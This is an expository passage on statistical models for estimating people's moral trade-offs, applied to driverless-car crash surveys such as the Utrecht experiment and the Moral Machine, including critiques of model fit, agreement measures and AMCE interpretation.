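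A *hierarchical Bayesian model* estimates weights for each person while drawing them towards those of the group. It has at least two levels, the individual weights and the group distribution they come from. The analyst states in advance, in a "prior", what she considers plausible for the group. Software then estimates both levels together and gives a range of credible values for each person instead of a single number.

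How far a person's estimate moves from the group's mean depends on how precisely her own answers determine her weight. Suppose the group's weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and one respondent's answers alone suggest a weight of 3. If the standard error of that figure is 1.5, the combined estimate is 2, halfway between her figure and the group's mean. If she answers more cards and the standard error falls to 0.5, the estimate becomes 2.8.

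*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applied such a model to an online survey about driverless cars. The model started from the group's norms and estimated each respondent's preferences from a session of 13 scenarios.

As in a mixed logit, the usual assumption is that people's weights follow a normal curve around the group's mean. A dissenter who answers only a few cards will therefore look more moderate than she is. If the population consists of separate camps, the analyst can add groups with different means. The prior also lets the software give an answer when the data are thin, even for 119 parameters and 87 respondents, but much of that answer will then come from the prior. Analysts can check this by changing the prior and seeing whether their conclusions change.

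### The case for fewer parameters

A *parsimonious model* has few enough parameters that researchers can estimate it reliably and interpret it easily. A model with more parameters nearly always fits the data at hand better, because the extra parameters can match chance patterns in the sample. This is called *overfitting*, and in a moral survey it may lead researchers to report factions that a second sample would not contain.

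Small samples also make estimates unstable. If many combinations of means, standard deviations and correlations fit almost equally well, leaving out five respondents or using different random draws may change the result noticeably. An estimate that 25 per cent of people oppose an age preference is of little use to a legislator if it could as easily have been 10 or 40 per cent.

Interpretability is another reason to prefer a simpler model. Members of a parliamentary committee can discuss 14 weights and ask whether a child should count for so much, but few of them could form an opinion about the 91 correlations between them. Interpretability matters more here than in a forecast of bus passengers because a rule that affects who is hurt needs public scrutiny.

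But simpler models also rest on assumptions about how people differ. Leaving out a standard deviation means assuming that everyone agrees about that attribute, and leaving out a correlation means assuming that two opinions are unrelated. With a small sample, a sensible compromise is to let only one or two contested weights vary, which would take 15 or 16 parameters in the Utrecht case.

### AIC, BIC and cross-validation

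Analysts use *information criteria* to judge whether a better fit justifies the extra parameters. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2LL

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2LL

Here k is the number of parameters, LL is the log-likelihood and n is the sample size. Lower values are better. An added parameter improves AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, and improves BIC with n = 87 only if it raises it by more than 2.2. Going from 28 parameters to 119 would therefore require the log-likelihood to rise by more than 91 to improve AIC and by more than 203 to improve BIC.

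AIC and BIC can favor different models. For the French doctors, AIC was lowest with five classes and BIC with four, and Ammi and Peyron kept four. Their published BIC values for the mixed logit and the latent class model aren't comparable, because they used 3,390 rows of data to calculate the first and 303 people for the second. With n = 303 for both, BIC favors their more flexible mixed logit, at 1,879 against 1,958 for the four classes. AIC is 1,801 for the mixed logit and 1,784 for the four classes, which favors the classes. The data therefore don't settle whether these doctors form groups or lie along a range.

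*Cross-validation* tests a model's predictions on data that wasn't used to estimate it. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts called folds, estimates the model on four, predicts the answers in the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been left out once. When people have answered several cards each, the analyst should put all of one person's answers in the same fold. Otherwise a model with individual estimates will score well because it was estimated partly on answers from the same people it is tested on, whereas a legislator needs to know how well the results carry over to people who never took the survey.

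### A mixed logit that fitted worse

The choice experiment on AI principles in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* shows how easily an analyst can misread a comparison of models. The researchers fitted the pooled logit to participants from the United States, China, Germany and Australia together, then to each country separately, and compared the fits with a *likelihood-ratio test*. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, and its degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters, here 36. If the countries shared the same weights and scale, the statistic would average about 36 and exceed 51 only one time in twenty. It was 105.48, so the countries differed in their weights, their scale or both.

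They then fitted a mixed logit to capture differences between individuals. Its log-likelihood was −6,227.0, worse than the pooled logit's −6,151.2, so they concluded that the added complexity brought no benefit and went back to the pooled model. But a mixed logit of this kind becomes a pooled logit when its standard deviations are zero, so on the same data its best fit can't be worse. The negative test statistic they report, −151.59, probably means the software failed to find the best solution or something was wrong with the specification, and it isn't evidence that people agree.

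Their latent class model is strong evidence of disagreement. Four classes raised the log-likelihood to −5,859.7 with 47 parameters (a count derived from the published AIC). A 66-parameter logit that let weights differ by country and by use (medical, financial or educational) reached only −6,029.2. Grouping people by their answers therefore explained much more than letting weights vary by country and use. Age, gender, attitudes to AI and self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict which class a person belonged to.

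One class, with 8 per cent of the sample, had a weight of 2.08 on avoiding harm, while no other class had a weight above 0.18. This class accounts for about two thirds of the average weight across the classes. A difference in scale can't explain the contrast, because the ratio of the weight on harm to the weight on privacy is about 3 in this class and less than 0.1 in another class that cared mostly about privacy. The pooled weight on avoiding harm was 0.14, fifth among the 11 principles, which doesn't show that a few people put it far above everything else.

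### People already surveyed and strangers

Even a mixed logit that fits very well may predict a stranger's choice no better than a pooled logit. Hess and van Cranenburgh explain why with an example of two equally common types of people, one choosing the first of two options 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. For someone of unknown type, the forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as in a model that ignores the types. But once the analyst has seen one choice, the probability that the same person will repeat it is 0.82. The mixed logit's advantage comes from linking each person's answers, which doesn't help with a stranger who has no earlier answers.

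Linking each person's choices in this way can raise a model's log-likelihood. Hess and van Cranenburgh prove that a mixed logit's log-likelihood equals the total score of a series of forecasts, each of which uses all of the person's earlier choices. They then split the improvement over a model without mixing into a part from linking each person's choices and a part from better predictions of single choices. In a survey of 2,147 people in the UK about COVID-19 vaccines, the mixed model improved the log-likelihood by 1,475 points, of which linking choices contributed 1,375. It predicted the choices of held-out respondents hardly any better than the model without mixing.

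In Hess and van Cranenburgh's travel data, 373 people recorded a median of 27 trips each. The mixed logit fitted these data better than the pooled logit by 986 points, but it was worse at predicting the trips of people left out of the fitting. It gave the option they chose an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the pooled logit. Part of the reason is that people repeat choices for reasons other than stable preferences. Someone who drives to work in the morning, for example, has to bring the car home in the evening. The mixed logit can account for such repetition only by estimating larger differences in taste between people. The standard deviation for the general appeal of walking was 1.65 in the usual estimate, but 0.01 when Hess and van Cranenburgh treated each trip separately in fitting the same model.

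Their data do not concern moral choices, but the mechanism could easily affect a crash survey in which respondents repeat earlier answers just to be consistent. In a mixed logit, this repetition will appear as stable conviction, and the analyst may overestimate how deeply people disagree. Longer surveys could make this worse. When Hess and van Cranenburgh kept only two trips per person, the mixed logit predicted the choices of people outside the sample slightly better than the pooled logit did, but with five or more trips it predicted them worse.

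Mixed logit can forecast the choices of a new person or the next answer of a known respondent, and software can easily hide the difference. The package described in *logitr* (2022) makes mixed logit predictions by drawing weights from the population distribution, which gives the forecast for a new person. To predict a known respondent's next answer, an analyst has to condition on that respondent's earlier answers.

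A mixed logit can estimate that about 25 per cent of people oppose an age preference without identifying who they are. This suits a designer of vehicle rules, whose main purpose isn't to predict individual strangers' choices. The figure is only as good as the estimated spread of preferences, which can be wrong even when the model fits the data well.

### Simple models and a neural network

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) tested a model much more complex than mixed logit. The paper used about 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare. It compared a neural network of more than 3,000 parameters with a logit model of 22 (one for each of 20 characters, one for swerving and one for crossing illegally). On answers held back for testing, the network was right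 76.8 per cent of the time and the logit model 75.6 per cent. With small samples the logit model did better, because the network had too little data to find reliable patterns.

AIC couldn't guide the choice here. With 15 million answers, improving the log-likelihood by an average of only 0.001 per answer adds up to 15,000 points, far more than the penalty for 3,000 parameters. Agrawal and colleagues instead used the network to find out what the simple model was missing. They looked for the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions differed most from the network's, rather than from the raw data, because the largest gaps between a model and raw data are often noise. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4 per cent of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of four animals, although only 11 to 26 per cent did so in 44 similar dilemmas.

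The comparison showed that respondents wanted to save humans over animals even when the humans were crossing illegally and the car had to swerve. The simple model had added up the penalties for swerving and illegal crossing and often predicted the opposite. After the researchers added this principle and several others to the simple model, its accuracy reached 76.8 per cent, equal to the network's, and they could still read every weight. They also tested some of the patterns in new experiments. In one, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than other humans.

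This is strong evidence that a readable model can predict average choices as well as a complex one, if someone puts in the work to find the right attributes. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the highest possible accuracy at 80.4 per cent, the score from always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma. Almost one answer in five therefore went against the majority, and because all the models were pooled, none of them can show how much of this was disagreement.

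Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* and recommend combining standard choice models with machine learning. In their view, machine learning methods are more flexible and predict better, while standard choice models are easy to interpret but leave out much of moral reasoning, such as emotions, rules of thumb and respect for rights. A mixed logit gives each person different weights, but this would not answer the criticism because the model still adds up attributes in the same way for everyone.

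### Choosing a model

A pooled logit is a reasonable way to estimate average trade-offs from a small sample, provided that researchers present the result as an average and look for disagreement by other means. For example, they can count how many respondents always favour the younger victim and how many always favour the older one. If opinion on one attribute seems divided, they can let its weight vary across respondents and keep the other weights fixed.

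A mixed logit suits a researcher who wants to know how many people oppose a particular distinction and has enough respondents answering several cards each. She should try more than one distribution and report how much the estimated size of the minority changes. A latent class model is more useful to a legislator who wants to know which combinations of views exist and how many people hold each, especially if the same groups appear in a fresh sample. Ammi and Peyron used both models for this reason. The mixed logit showed which attributes divided the doctors most, and the latent classes showed how views on those attributes related to the doctors' other preferences.

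Hierarchical Bayesian models suit uses that need each person's own weights, such as a vehicle that follows its owner's moral preferences, or a procedure that estimates individual preferences and then combines them. A neural network is worth using when researchers have millions of answers and suspect that their list of attributes is incomplete.

An aggregated rule also needs a sample large enough to detect the objections that would count against it. If 5 per cent of the public firmly rejected a distinction by age, a survey of 87 people would include about four of them, and researchers could not reliably identify what those four had in common, whichever model they used.

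## Choice experiments with crash scenarios

For the Utrecht experiment, Gros and colleagues recruited 89 people through posters and announcements on a university campus. On each card, participants chose between two actions by an automated vehicle or marked neither. The researchers excluded two people after attention checks, which included a card with one option that was better in every respect. The other 87 answered 24 cards each, for a total of 2,088. The researchers used the answers to estimate their ethical goal function, which they present as the first ethical framework for automated vehicles to be turned into a working model with data.

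### Thirty cards and a two-stage rule

Each action on a card had six attributes with four possible levels.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | None; minor injury; severe injury; death |
| Psychological damage | None; momentary fear; short-term trauma; lasting trauma |
| Victim's moral responsibility | Ran into the road without looking; was distracted; was on a crosswalk; was pushed |
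| Fair innings | Over 80; 50–70; 20–49; child |
| Legality of the car's action | Legal; briefly enters a bus lane; speeds by 10–20 km/h; runs a red light or drives on the wrong side |
| Environmental harm | Minimal; low; moderate; high |

"Fair innings" is the idea that someone who has had a full life has a weaker claim to be saved than someone who has not. Five of the attributes came from earlier experiments by Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in which participants rated the importance of each consideration separately. The researchers added environmental harm because participants had suggested it.

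Software generated 30 cards, and each person saw a random 24 of them, so about 70 people answered each card. Twelve cards were "critical", meaning that both actions led to severe injury or death. On the other 18, both led to a minor injury or none. The researchers never mixed the two levels of harm on one card because they expected people to avoid severe physical harm whatever else was at stake, so mixed cards would have revealed little about the other attributes.

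The vehicle's rule has two stages. If one action leads to severe injury or death and the other does not, the vehicle takes the less harmful action and ignores everything else. If both actions fall in the same harm group, it adds up the weights of the six attributes and takes the action with the higher total. It uses different weights for critical and non-critical cases.

No card in the main experiment tested the first stage. The researchers based it on a pilot study of ten participants, in which physical harm consistently dominated people's choices. All the participants in the main experiment later agreed that a vehicle should always take physical harm into account, but this does not mean that nothing could ever outweigh it. Some described a trade-off of accepting the death of someone over 80 to spare a child a lifetime of post-traumatic stress. The first stage would never allow this if the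 child were physically unhurt.

For the second stage, Gros and colleagues chose a pooled logit, partly to avoid overfitting. It gives weights that are easy to interpret and suits a small number of attributes, whereas a mixed logit would have needed a larger sample and more computing power. They call the study a proof of concept and leave mixed logit to future work with more data. The pooled logit was a reasonable choice for a sample of 87 people.

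### Reading the weights

In critical cases, the published weights are +0.455 for a severe injury and −0.697 for a death. Every critical action led to one or the other, so only the difference of −1.15 affects the predicted choice between two actions. The plus sign does not mean that people found severe injuries attractive. The table below gives differences calculated from the published weights. A negative number means that the change makes an action less acceptable.

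| Change in one attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Death instead of severe injury | −1.15 | – |
| Minor injury instead of none | – | −1.12 |
| Lasting trauma instead of short-term trauma | −0.55 | −1.46 |
| Victim on a crosswalk instead of running out without looking | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Victim aged 20–49 instead of over 80 | −1.77 | −0.15 |
| Child instead of someone over 80 | −1.30 | −0.32 |
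| Car commits a severe violation instead of driving legally | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| High environmental harm instead of minimal | −0.60 | −0.66 |

Only ratios within a column are safe to compare, because the two columns come from separate models and people may have answered one kind of card more consistently than the other. Relative to the victim's innocence, a severe traffic violation counts about equally in critical cases and about twice as much in non-critical cases.

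In critical cases, blame and legality outweigh the difference between a severe injury and a death. If the car must either kill a pedestrian who ran into the road without looking or severely injure one on a crosswalk, and everything else is equal, it kills the careless pedestrian, because the death scores −1.15 and the injury −1.89. It would also kill someone rather than run a red light and severely injure someone else, an option that scores −1.87. The first stage does not prevent either result, because it puts severe injury and death in the same group.

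The model predicts that about two thirds of answers would favour each of these decisions and a third would oppose it. A vehicle that follows the weights would make the same decision every time. Yet only 13 per cent of participants said a vehicle should always take legality into account, and 21 per cent said it never should.

The critical weights are also less reliable than they look. The six attributes involve 14 differences between levels in critical cases (one each for physical and psychological harm, and three for each of the others). Twelve cards give only twelve comparisons between two actions, too few to determine 14 differences, just as one card was too few to determine three weights in the invented example. The rest of the information has to come from people who chose neither action, which is about 28 answers at the average rate of 3.4 per cent. Separating the attributes properly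 would have required more cards, because adding participants would only have measured the same twelve comparisons more precisely.

This may explain why so many of the estimated weights are strongly correlated. Correlations were stronger than 0.8 for 13 pairs of weights in the critical model and 30 pairs in the non-critical model. They show how hard it is to tell two weights apart with these cards, and Gros and colleagues treat them this way when they drop or merge levels to simplify the model. But they also interpret some correlations as signs that people link harm, blame and legality in their moral thinking. A pooled logit cannot support that interpretation because it estimates only one weight per level for everyone, so its correlations cannot show how individual people connect these ideas.

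The critical weights for age are too uncertain to show whether sparing a child or a 30-year-old has priority. The estimates favour sparing the 30-year-old, but their standard errors are 0.63 and 0.66.

### Fit and accuracy

The researchers measured fit with rho-squared, which is 1 minus the ratio of the fitted model's log-likelihood to that of a comparison model giving each of the three answers a probability of one third. They report 0.43 for critical cases and 0.46 for non-critical ones, and describe the fit as strong. For the 837 critical answers, the fitted model's log-likelihood is −523.9 and the comparison model's is 837 × ln(1/3), or −919.5.

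A baseline that gives each of the three options a one-third probability is easy to beat when hardly anyone chooses neither action. If 3.4 per cent choose neither and the rest divide evenly between the two actions, a model based only on these shares, without harm, age or blame, would already reach a rho-squared of about 0.25. More than half of the published 0.43 therefore reflects people's willingness to choose an action at all, and the attributes improve the fit by much less than the full figure.

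For cross-validation, the researchers reduced each model to about 14 parameters and left out answers in which participants chose neither action. The simplified models predicted 63.8 per cent of the remaining choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Accuracy across the five folds ranged from 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. The published weights come from the larger models, so the cross-validation did not test them.

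Each person gave 24 answers and the folds contained 417 or 418, so the researchers must have divided the data by answer, not by person. Each card had about 70 answers, so practically every card in a test fold also appeared in the data used to fit the model. The 63.8 per cent therefore measures how well the model predicts further answers to the same 30 cards. It does not measure how well the weights would apply to a crash that nobody in the survey had considered, which is what a vehicle would need them for.

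### Krippendorff's alpha

Gros and colleagues also measured how far participants agreed with one another, and knew of no other published study of vehicle ethics that reports such a figure. They used *Krippendorff's alpha*, a measure of agreement that works even when people have answered different subsets of the cards:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, here the share of pairs of answers to the same card that differ. D_e is the disagreement expected from pairing answers at random, regardless of card. Alpha is 1 if everyone gives the same answer to each card, and 0 if people agree no more than they would by chance.

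The result was 0.29. If we ignore the few answers that chose neither action and assume that people chose the two actions equally often overall, D_e is 0.5 and D_o is 0.71 × 0.5, or about 0.36. Two participants who answered the same card would then have agreed about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

On the same assumptions, alpha also limits how accurate a pooled model can be, because the best it can do is predict the majority's answer to each card. If the majority were the same size on every card, an alpha of 0.29 would put it at 77 per cent. If some cards were unanimous and the rest split evenly, the average majority would be only about 65 per cent. The highest possible accuracy is therefore between about 65 and 77 per cent. This makes 63.8 per cent seem a better prediction but a weaker basis for a rule, since many of the errors are unavoidable for any model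 that gives everyone the same weights.

The conventional benchmarks for alpha are 0.67 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for firm ones. They come from content analysis, where several people classify the same material and a disagreement usually means someone made a mistake. Moral choices have no answer key, so a low alpha does not by itself mean the data are faulty. Alpha also depends on which cards are included. If the researchers had added 15 cards with an obviously better option, and everyone had agreed on those, alpha would have risen to about 0.53 without any change in people's views.

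The researchers interpret 0.29 as evidence that people "hold legitimately different moral values". In support, they note that participants passed the attention checks, rarely refused to choose, and answered consistently enough for the model to predict their choices better than chance. They add that students may look like a homogeneous sample but still have different values.

They are probably right that some of the disagreement is real, but their evidence does not show how much. Alpha compares different people, so, like a pooled logit, it cannot separate disagreement from hesitation. The attention checks removed people who were not reading, but someone can read carefully and still be undecided. Two thirds of participants said they were only "somewhat confident" in their decisions, and some said they might answer differently another time. The questionnaire repeated at least one card, but the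 paper does not report how often people gave the same answer twice.

The researchers report that participants switched between the options on 55.8 per cent of consecutive cards, and take this as a sign that participants were responding to the content. But someone clicking at random, with the same overall share of choices for each option, would have switched about 53 per cent of the time.

Pooling also makes the result on age hard to interpret. Gros and colleagues note that participants often called fair innings ethically problematic, although it clearly influenced their choices. They infer that people's practical choices differ from their stated principles. That may be correct, but the people who objected may not be the people whose choices produced the weight. About one participant in eight said that a vehicle should never consider fair innings. If those ten or so people ignored age on their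 cards and the others favoured the young, the pooled weight would still be large without anyone being inconsistent.

The researchers say they aim to make "patterns of consensus and divergence transparent" rather than to resolve disagreement. Alpha shows plenty of divergence but no pattern, because it does not identify the attributes on which people disagree. The researchers recommend latent class models, which could lead to several goal functions for different moral outlooks, and mixed logit models to capture the full range of preferences. Their data are in a public repository, so another team could try a simple version of either.

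They also plan to show participants the decisions the model would make, with the reasons for them, and ask whether these are acceptable. Dissenters could then object to particular decisions. The researchers would still need to decide how many objections are enough to change the rule, and they acknowledge that the field has not agreed on whose preferences should prevail when people disagree.

### Driver protection and liability in Korea

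A much larger experiment did let weights vary between people. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 people in Korea which automated vehicles they would prefer. The vehicles differed in five attributes: whether they protected the driver or the pedestrian, who was responsible for an accident, the yearly probability of an accident, whether the algorithm was personalised, and the price. The researchers fitted a mixed logit model using Bayesian estimation.

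People clearly preferred vehicles that were less likely to have accidents, and vehicles whose manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver. Whether a vehicle protected the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on average. Kim and colleagues conclude that consumers care more about measurable safety and clear liability than about "abstract ethical logic".

But an average near zero can also result from opposite preferences cancelling out, and the study contains some evidence for this. Men, people in cities and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer vehicles that protect the driver. If these groups lean towards the driver, others must lean towards the pedestrian to bring the average close to zero, so indifference probably doesn't fully explain the result.

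The standard deviation of this weight, read alongside the other weights, would show how much the disagreement matters. If the mean is zero, a normal curve puts half the population on each side, whatever its width. If the curve is narrow, people have mild leanings that they would give up for a small discount, and a legislator could impose either rule without much protest. If it is wide, many people would pay a lot, or accept a higher probability of an accident, to get the protection they want, and either rule would anger about half the public.

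People's answers also depend on the question they are asked. Kim and colleagues asked people what they would want as buyers, who expect to ride in the car. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people approve of vehicles that sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would not buy one. A weight estimated from buyers' choices therefore mixes moral views with self-interest, and a rule for everyone on the road arguably should not favor the buyer's interests in this way.

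### Passengers and pedestrians in Sweden

Habla, Kataria and colleagues, in *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024), asked a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes how a car should be programmed for one emergency. A large rock falls onto the road ahead, and the car can either hit it, killing everyone inside, or swerve, killing everyone on a pedestrian crossing. Each person made up to ten choices, with the numbers of passengers and pedestrians each varying from one to five, for a total of 12,815 decisions.

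The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a crash scenario. When everyone involved was an adult of the same age and nobody was to blame, 78 per cent of choices sacrificed the passengers. The figure fell to 61 per cent when the pedestrians were jaywalking and rose to 89 per cent when they were children crossing properly. Because the assignment was random, these differences are strong evidence that blame and age change people's choices.

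A majority of choices saved the larger number of people, but only 20 per cent of respondents saved the larger number every time they could. The second figure probably understates support for a rule that minimises deaths, because a single slip disqualifies a respondent. Someone who always means to save the most lives but misreads one card in twenty would get through eight cards without a mistake only 66 per cent of the time. Even so, slips alone could hardly reduce a consensus to 20 per cent. Habla and colleagues also suspect that their sample contains conflicting preferences, which these percentages cannot separate.

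They then used a choice model to describe the average respondent. In the first group, this respondent considers an additional passenger and an additional pedestrian equally important, but is very reluctant to kill the first pedestrian. She wants the car to swerve into one pedestrian only if that saves about four passengers, and into two only if it saves more than four. If the single pedestrian is jaywalking, saving about two passengers is enough. If the pedestrian is a child, the number is six, which the model extrapolated because no card had more than five passengers.

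Habla and colleagues connect the result with *threshold deontology*, the view that it is wrong to kill someone to save others unless enough lives are at stake. Some respondents may well reason like this, but disagreement between respondents could produce the same average. Suppose that 30 per cent of people would have the car swerve and kill one pedestrian to save at least two passengers, 25 per cent would do so only to save at least four, and 45 per cent never would. Most people would then want a car with two or three passengers to continue, but 55 per cent would want a car with four to swerve. The majority view changes at four passengers, although only a quarter of people have that threshold and the largest group rejects swerving altogether.

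Because respondents were randomly divided into groups, each saw only one version of the emergency, and the data cannot be used to tell whether the people who blame jaywalkers also favour children. A legislator who wanted to know how many people would reject a rule based on both blame and age would need an experiment that varies both for the same respondents, as the Utrecht cards did.

### What the cards leave out

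Researchers decide which considerations a respondent can express. When Gros and colleagues asked participants whether their six attributes completely covered the vehicle's decision, only 19 per cent said yes. Some wanted harm to the vehicle's occupants to count separately. Others mentioned social status or damage to the car, which the researchers had removed for simplicity. The researchers had also considered including a lottery but left it out, so someone who believed that a vehicle should pick its victim at random had no way to say so, and her answers would have looked like hesitation.

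The Utrecht and Swedish cards also described each outcome as certain, whereas a real vehicle must act on probabilities. In a representative German survey, Krügel and Uhl used interactive graphics to ask how a vehicle should position itself in ordinary traffic. Respondents were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, and did not simply want to minimise collisions. Conflicts between passengers and pedestrians may therefore be milder in everyday driving than on cards where one side must die. According to a North Carolina State University press release (Shipman, 2025), Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues ran an experiment on low-stakes traffic decisions because they thought research had neglected them.

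More realistic experiments can make disagreement harder to measure. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, participants sat in the driver's seat of a virtual car and decided which of two obstacles to run over. Long sessions in virtual reality can cause nausea, so each person completed only nine trials per condition and the researchers pooled everyone's answers. Text cards are less vivid but let researchers collect more answers from each person. How an experiment is set up can also change the answers. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, participants sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5 per cent of the time in the intuitive decision-making condition and 36.5 per cent of the time in the deliberate condition.

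The samples also limit the conclusions. The Swedish and German surveys were each nationally representative, so they support claims about the size of a majority in those countries. In the Utrecht experiment, 80 per cent of participants were between 18 and 24, nobody was over 54, and only 8 per cent relied mainly on a car. Gros and colleagues accept that their weights describe a student population and suggest repeating the experiment in other countries to find the weights there. The critical weights count the life of someone over 80 for less than that of a younger adult, though nobody close to 80 took part.

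## The Moral Machine survey: averages, countries and individuals

The Utrecht researchers had 87 respondents from one campus. The Moral Machine, an open website about driverless car crashes, drew millions of users, but they were not selected to represent any population. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. They launched the site in English in June 2016 and had added nine more languages by March 2017.

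### Thirteen dilemmas a session

In every dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. The user sees two pictures and clicks on the outcome she prefers. In one, the car stays on course and kills a group of one to five characters; in the other, it swerves and kills a different group. Death is certain for anyone the car hits. The 20 possible characters include a boy, an elderly woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

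A session has 13 dilemmas, built around nine factors. Six of the factors are the focus of two dilemmas each: species (humans or pets), number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. The thirteenth dilemma is entirely random. The other three factors vary across the dilemmas: whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether that group is in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

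In an age dilemma, the two groups have the same number of characters and the same mix of sexes. A boy and a woman might face a man and an elderly woman, so "young" means "younger". Excluding the random dilemma, there are about 26 million possible combinations.

### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues summarise the answers with the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), a political science measure that *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* introduced for surveys about candidates and immigrants. It is the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes. Because the site sets the attributes at random, an analyst can calculate it by comparing averages, without assuming a logit formula.

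Suppose users spare the younger group in 77.5 per cent of age dilemmas where the car can do so by staying on course, and in 71.5 per cent of those where it has to swerve to do so. If the two kinds are equally common, users spare the younger group 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group 25.5 per cent. The AMCE of youth is 0.745 − 0.255, or 0.49. In the same dilemmas, users let the car stay on course in 77.5 per cent of the first kind and 28.5 per cent of the second, which averages 53 per cent. They make it swerve in the other 47 per cent, so the AMCE for inaction is 0.53 − 0.47, or 0.06.

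The two starting percentages are hypothetical, but Awad and colleagues do report effects of 0.49 for age and 0.06 for inaction. The three largest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The smallest effect was for inaction, and the second smallest was for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Users also tended to spare women, the fit, those of higher status and people who crossed legally. The figure for status comes only from dilemmas that set homeless people against executives.

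An AMCE of 0.49 for age depends partly on how the researchers pair the groups, and is not the share of people who favour the young. Their age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. In a standard design, a group would sometimes face another of the same age, and would then be spared half the time. If same-age and different-age pairings were equally common, users would spare a younger group in 62.25 per cent of cases and an older one in 37.75 per cent, and the AMCE would fall to 0.245 with no change in anyone's views. Awad and colleagues expect that sometimes pairing like with like in this way would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species.

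The survey's results for single characters show how much users' choices depended on who was on the other side. In the random dilemmas, the probability of sparing a girl on her own was only 0.15 higher than that of sparing a lone adult. The girl and the adult each faced many kinds of groups, often larger ones, so age decided fewer cases. Users most often spared a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman, while a criminal ranked between a dog and a cat.

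### Demographic groups

The AMCE is still the main quantity in experiments of this type, according to *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026). Researchers who suspect that groups differ often calculate it separately for each group. Awad and colleagues did this with data from the 492,921 users who answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion.

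None of these characteristics reversed an average preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, although women did so more. The other groups compared, such as conservatives and progressives or the very religious and the non-religious, also leaned the same way on all nine preferences. When the researchers analysed all six characteristics together, none changed a preference by as much as 0.1. Among the largest differences, men's preference for sparing women was 0.06 weaker than women's, and a one-standard-deviation increase in religiosity went with a 0.09 stronger preference for sparing humans.

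Awad and colleagues call these variations "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers". That is too strong if policymakers want to know how many people would object to a rule. Suppose 70 per cent of people in every demographic group always spare the younger characters and 30 per cent always spare the older ones. Every group would then have an AMCE of 0.40, and comparing the groups would not reveal the 30 per cent who disagree. Comparisons by age and gender would also have missed the classes in the choice experiment on AI principles.

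### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and used software to group countries with similar results. They found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

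| Preference | How the clusters differ |
|---|---|
| Young over old | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Higher over lower status | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Humans over pets | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| Women over men; fit over unfit | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | Similar in all three |
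| Pedestrians over passengers | Similar in all three |

The same clusters appeared when the researchers used only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably do not explain them. Users' preferences also correlated with other characteristics of their countries. Users in individualistic cultures had stronger preferences for saving more people and the young. In countries with greater economic inequality, users favoured high-status characters more (a correlation of 0.41). Users in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally.

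These are mostly differences of degree. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues put all nine effects on a common scale that shows how far each country's result lies from the international average. A country can therefore be far below average on youth and still clearly favour the young. In the 87 countries for which they plot this preference against individualism, the AMCE for youth lies roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. Users thus spared the younger group about 70 per cent of the time in the least youth-favouring of these countries and about 80 per cent in the most. The share of answers within each country that spared the older group, 20 to 30 per cent, is larger than the 10-point gap between those two extremes.

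Some national figures are also imprecise. The country with the fewest respondents in the analysis had 101. If each completed one session, they would have given about 200 answers to age dilemmas, and the margin of error on the AMCE would be about 0.12 either way, more than half the gap between the highest and lowest countries.

### What the averages leave open

As with the pooled weight in the population of ten, an AMCE of 0.49 could come from people who all hesitate or from two camps that never waver. Each session contains two dilemmas about age, so analysts can roughly check which is the case. If every user had a 74.5 per cent chance of sparing the younger group, about 38 per cent would spare the younger group once and the older once. If users fell into two firm camps, almost none would. Real answers would be harder to interpret, because a user who cares mainly about the traffic light might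 switch between the two dilemmas without hesitating. Awad and colleagues have published the individual answers under anonymous identifiers, so others can try this check.

AMCEs also combine how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) criticise researchers who interpret AMCEs as majority preferences, showing that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from what most people want, even if everyone answers rationally.

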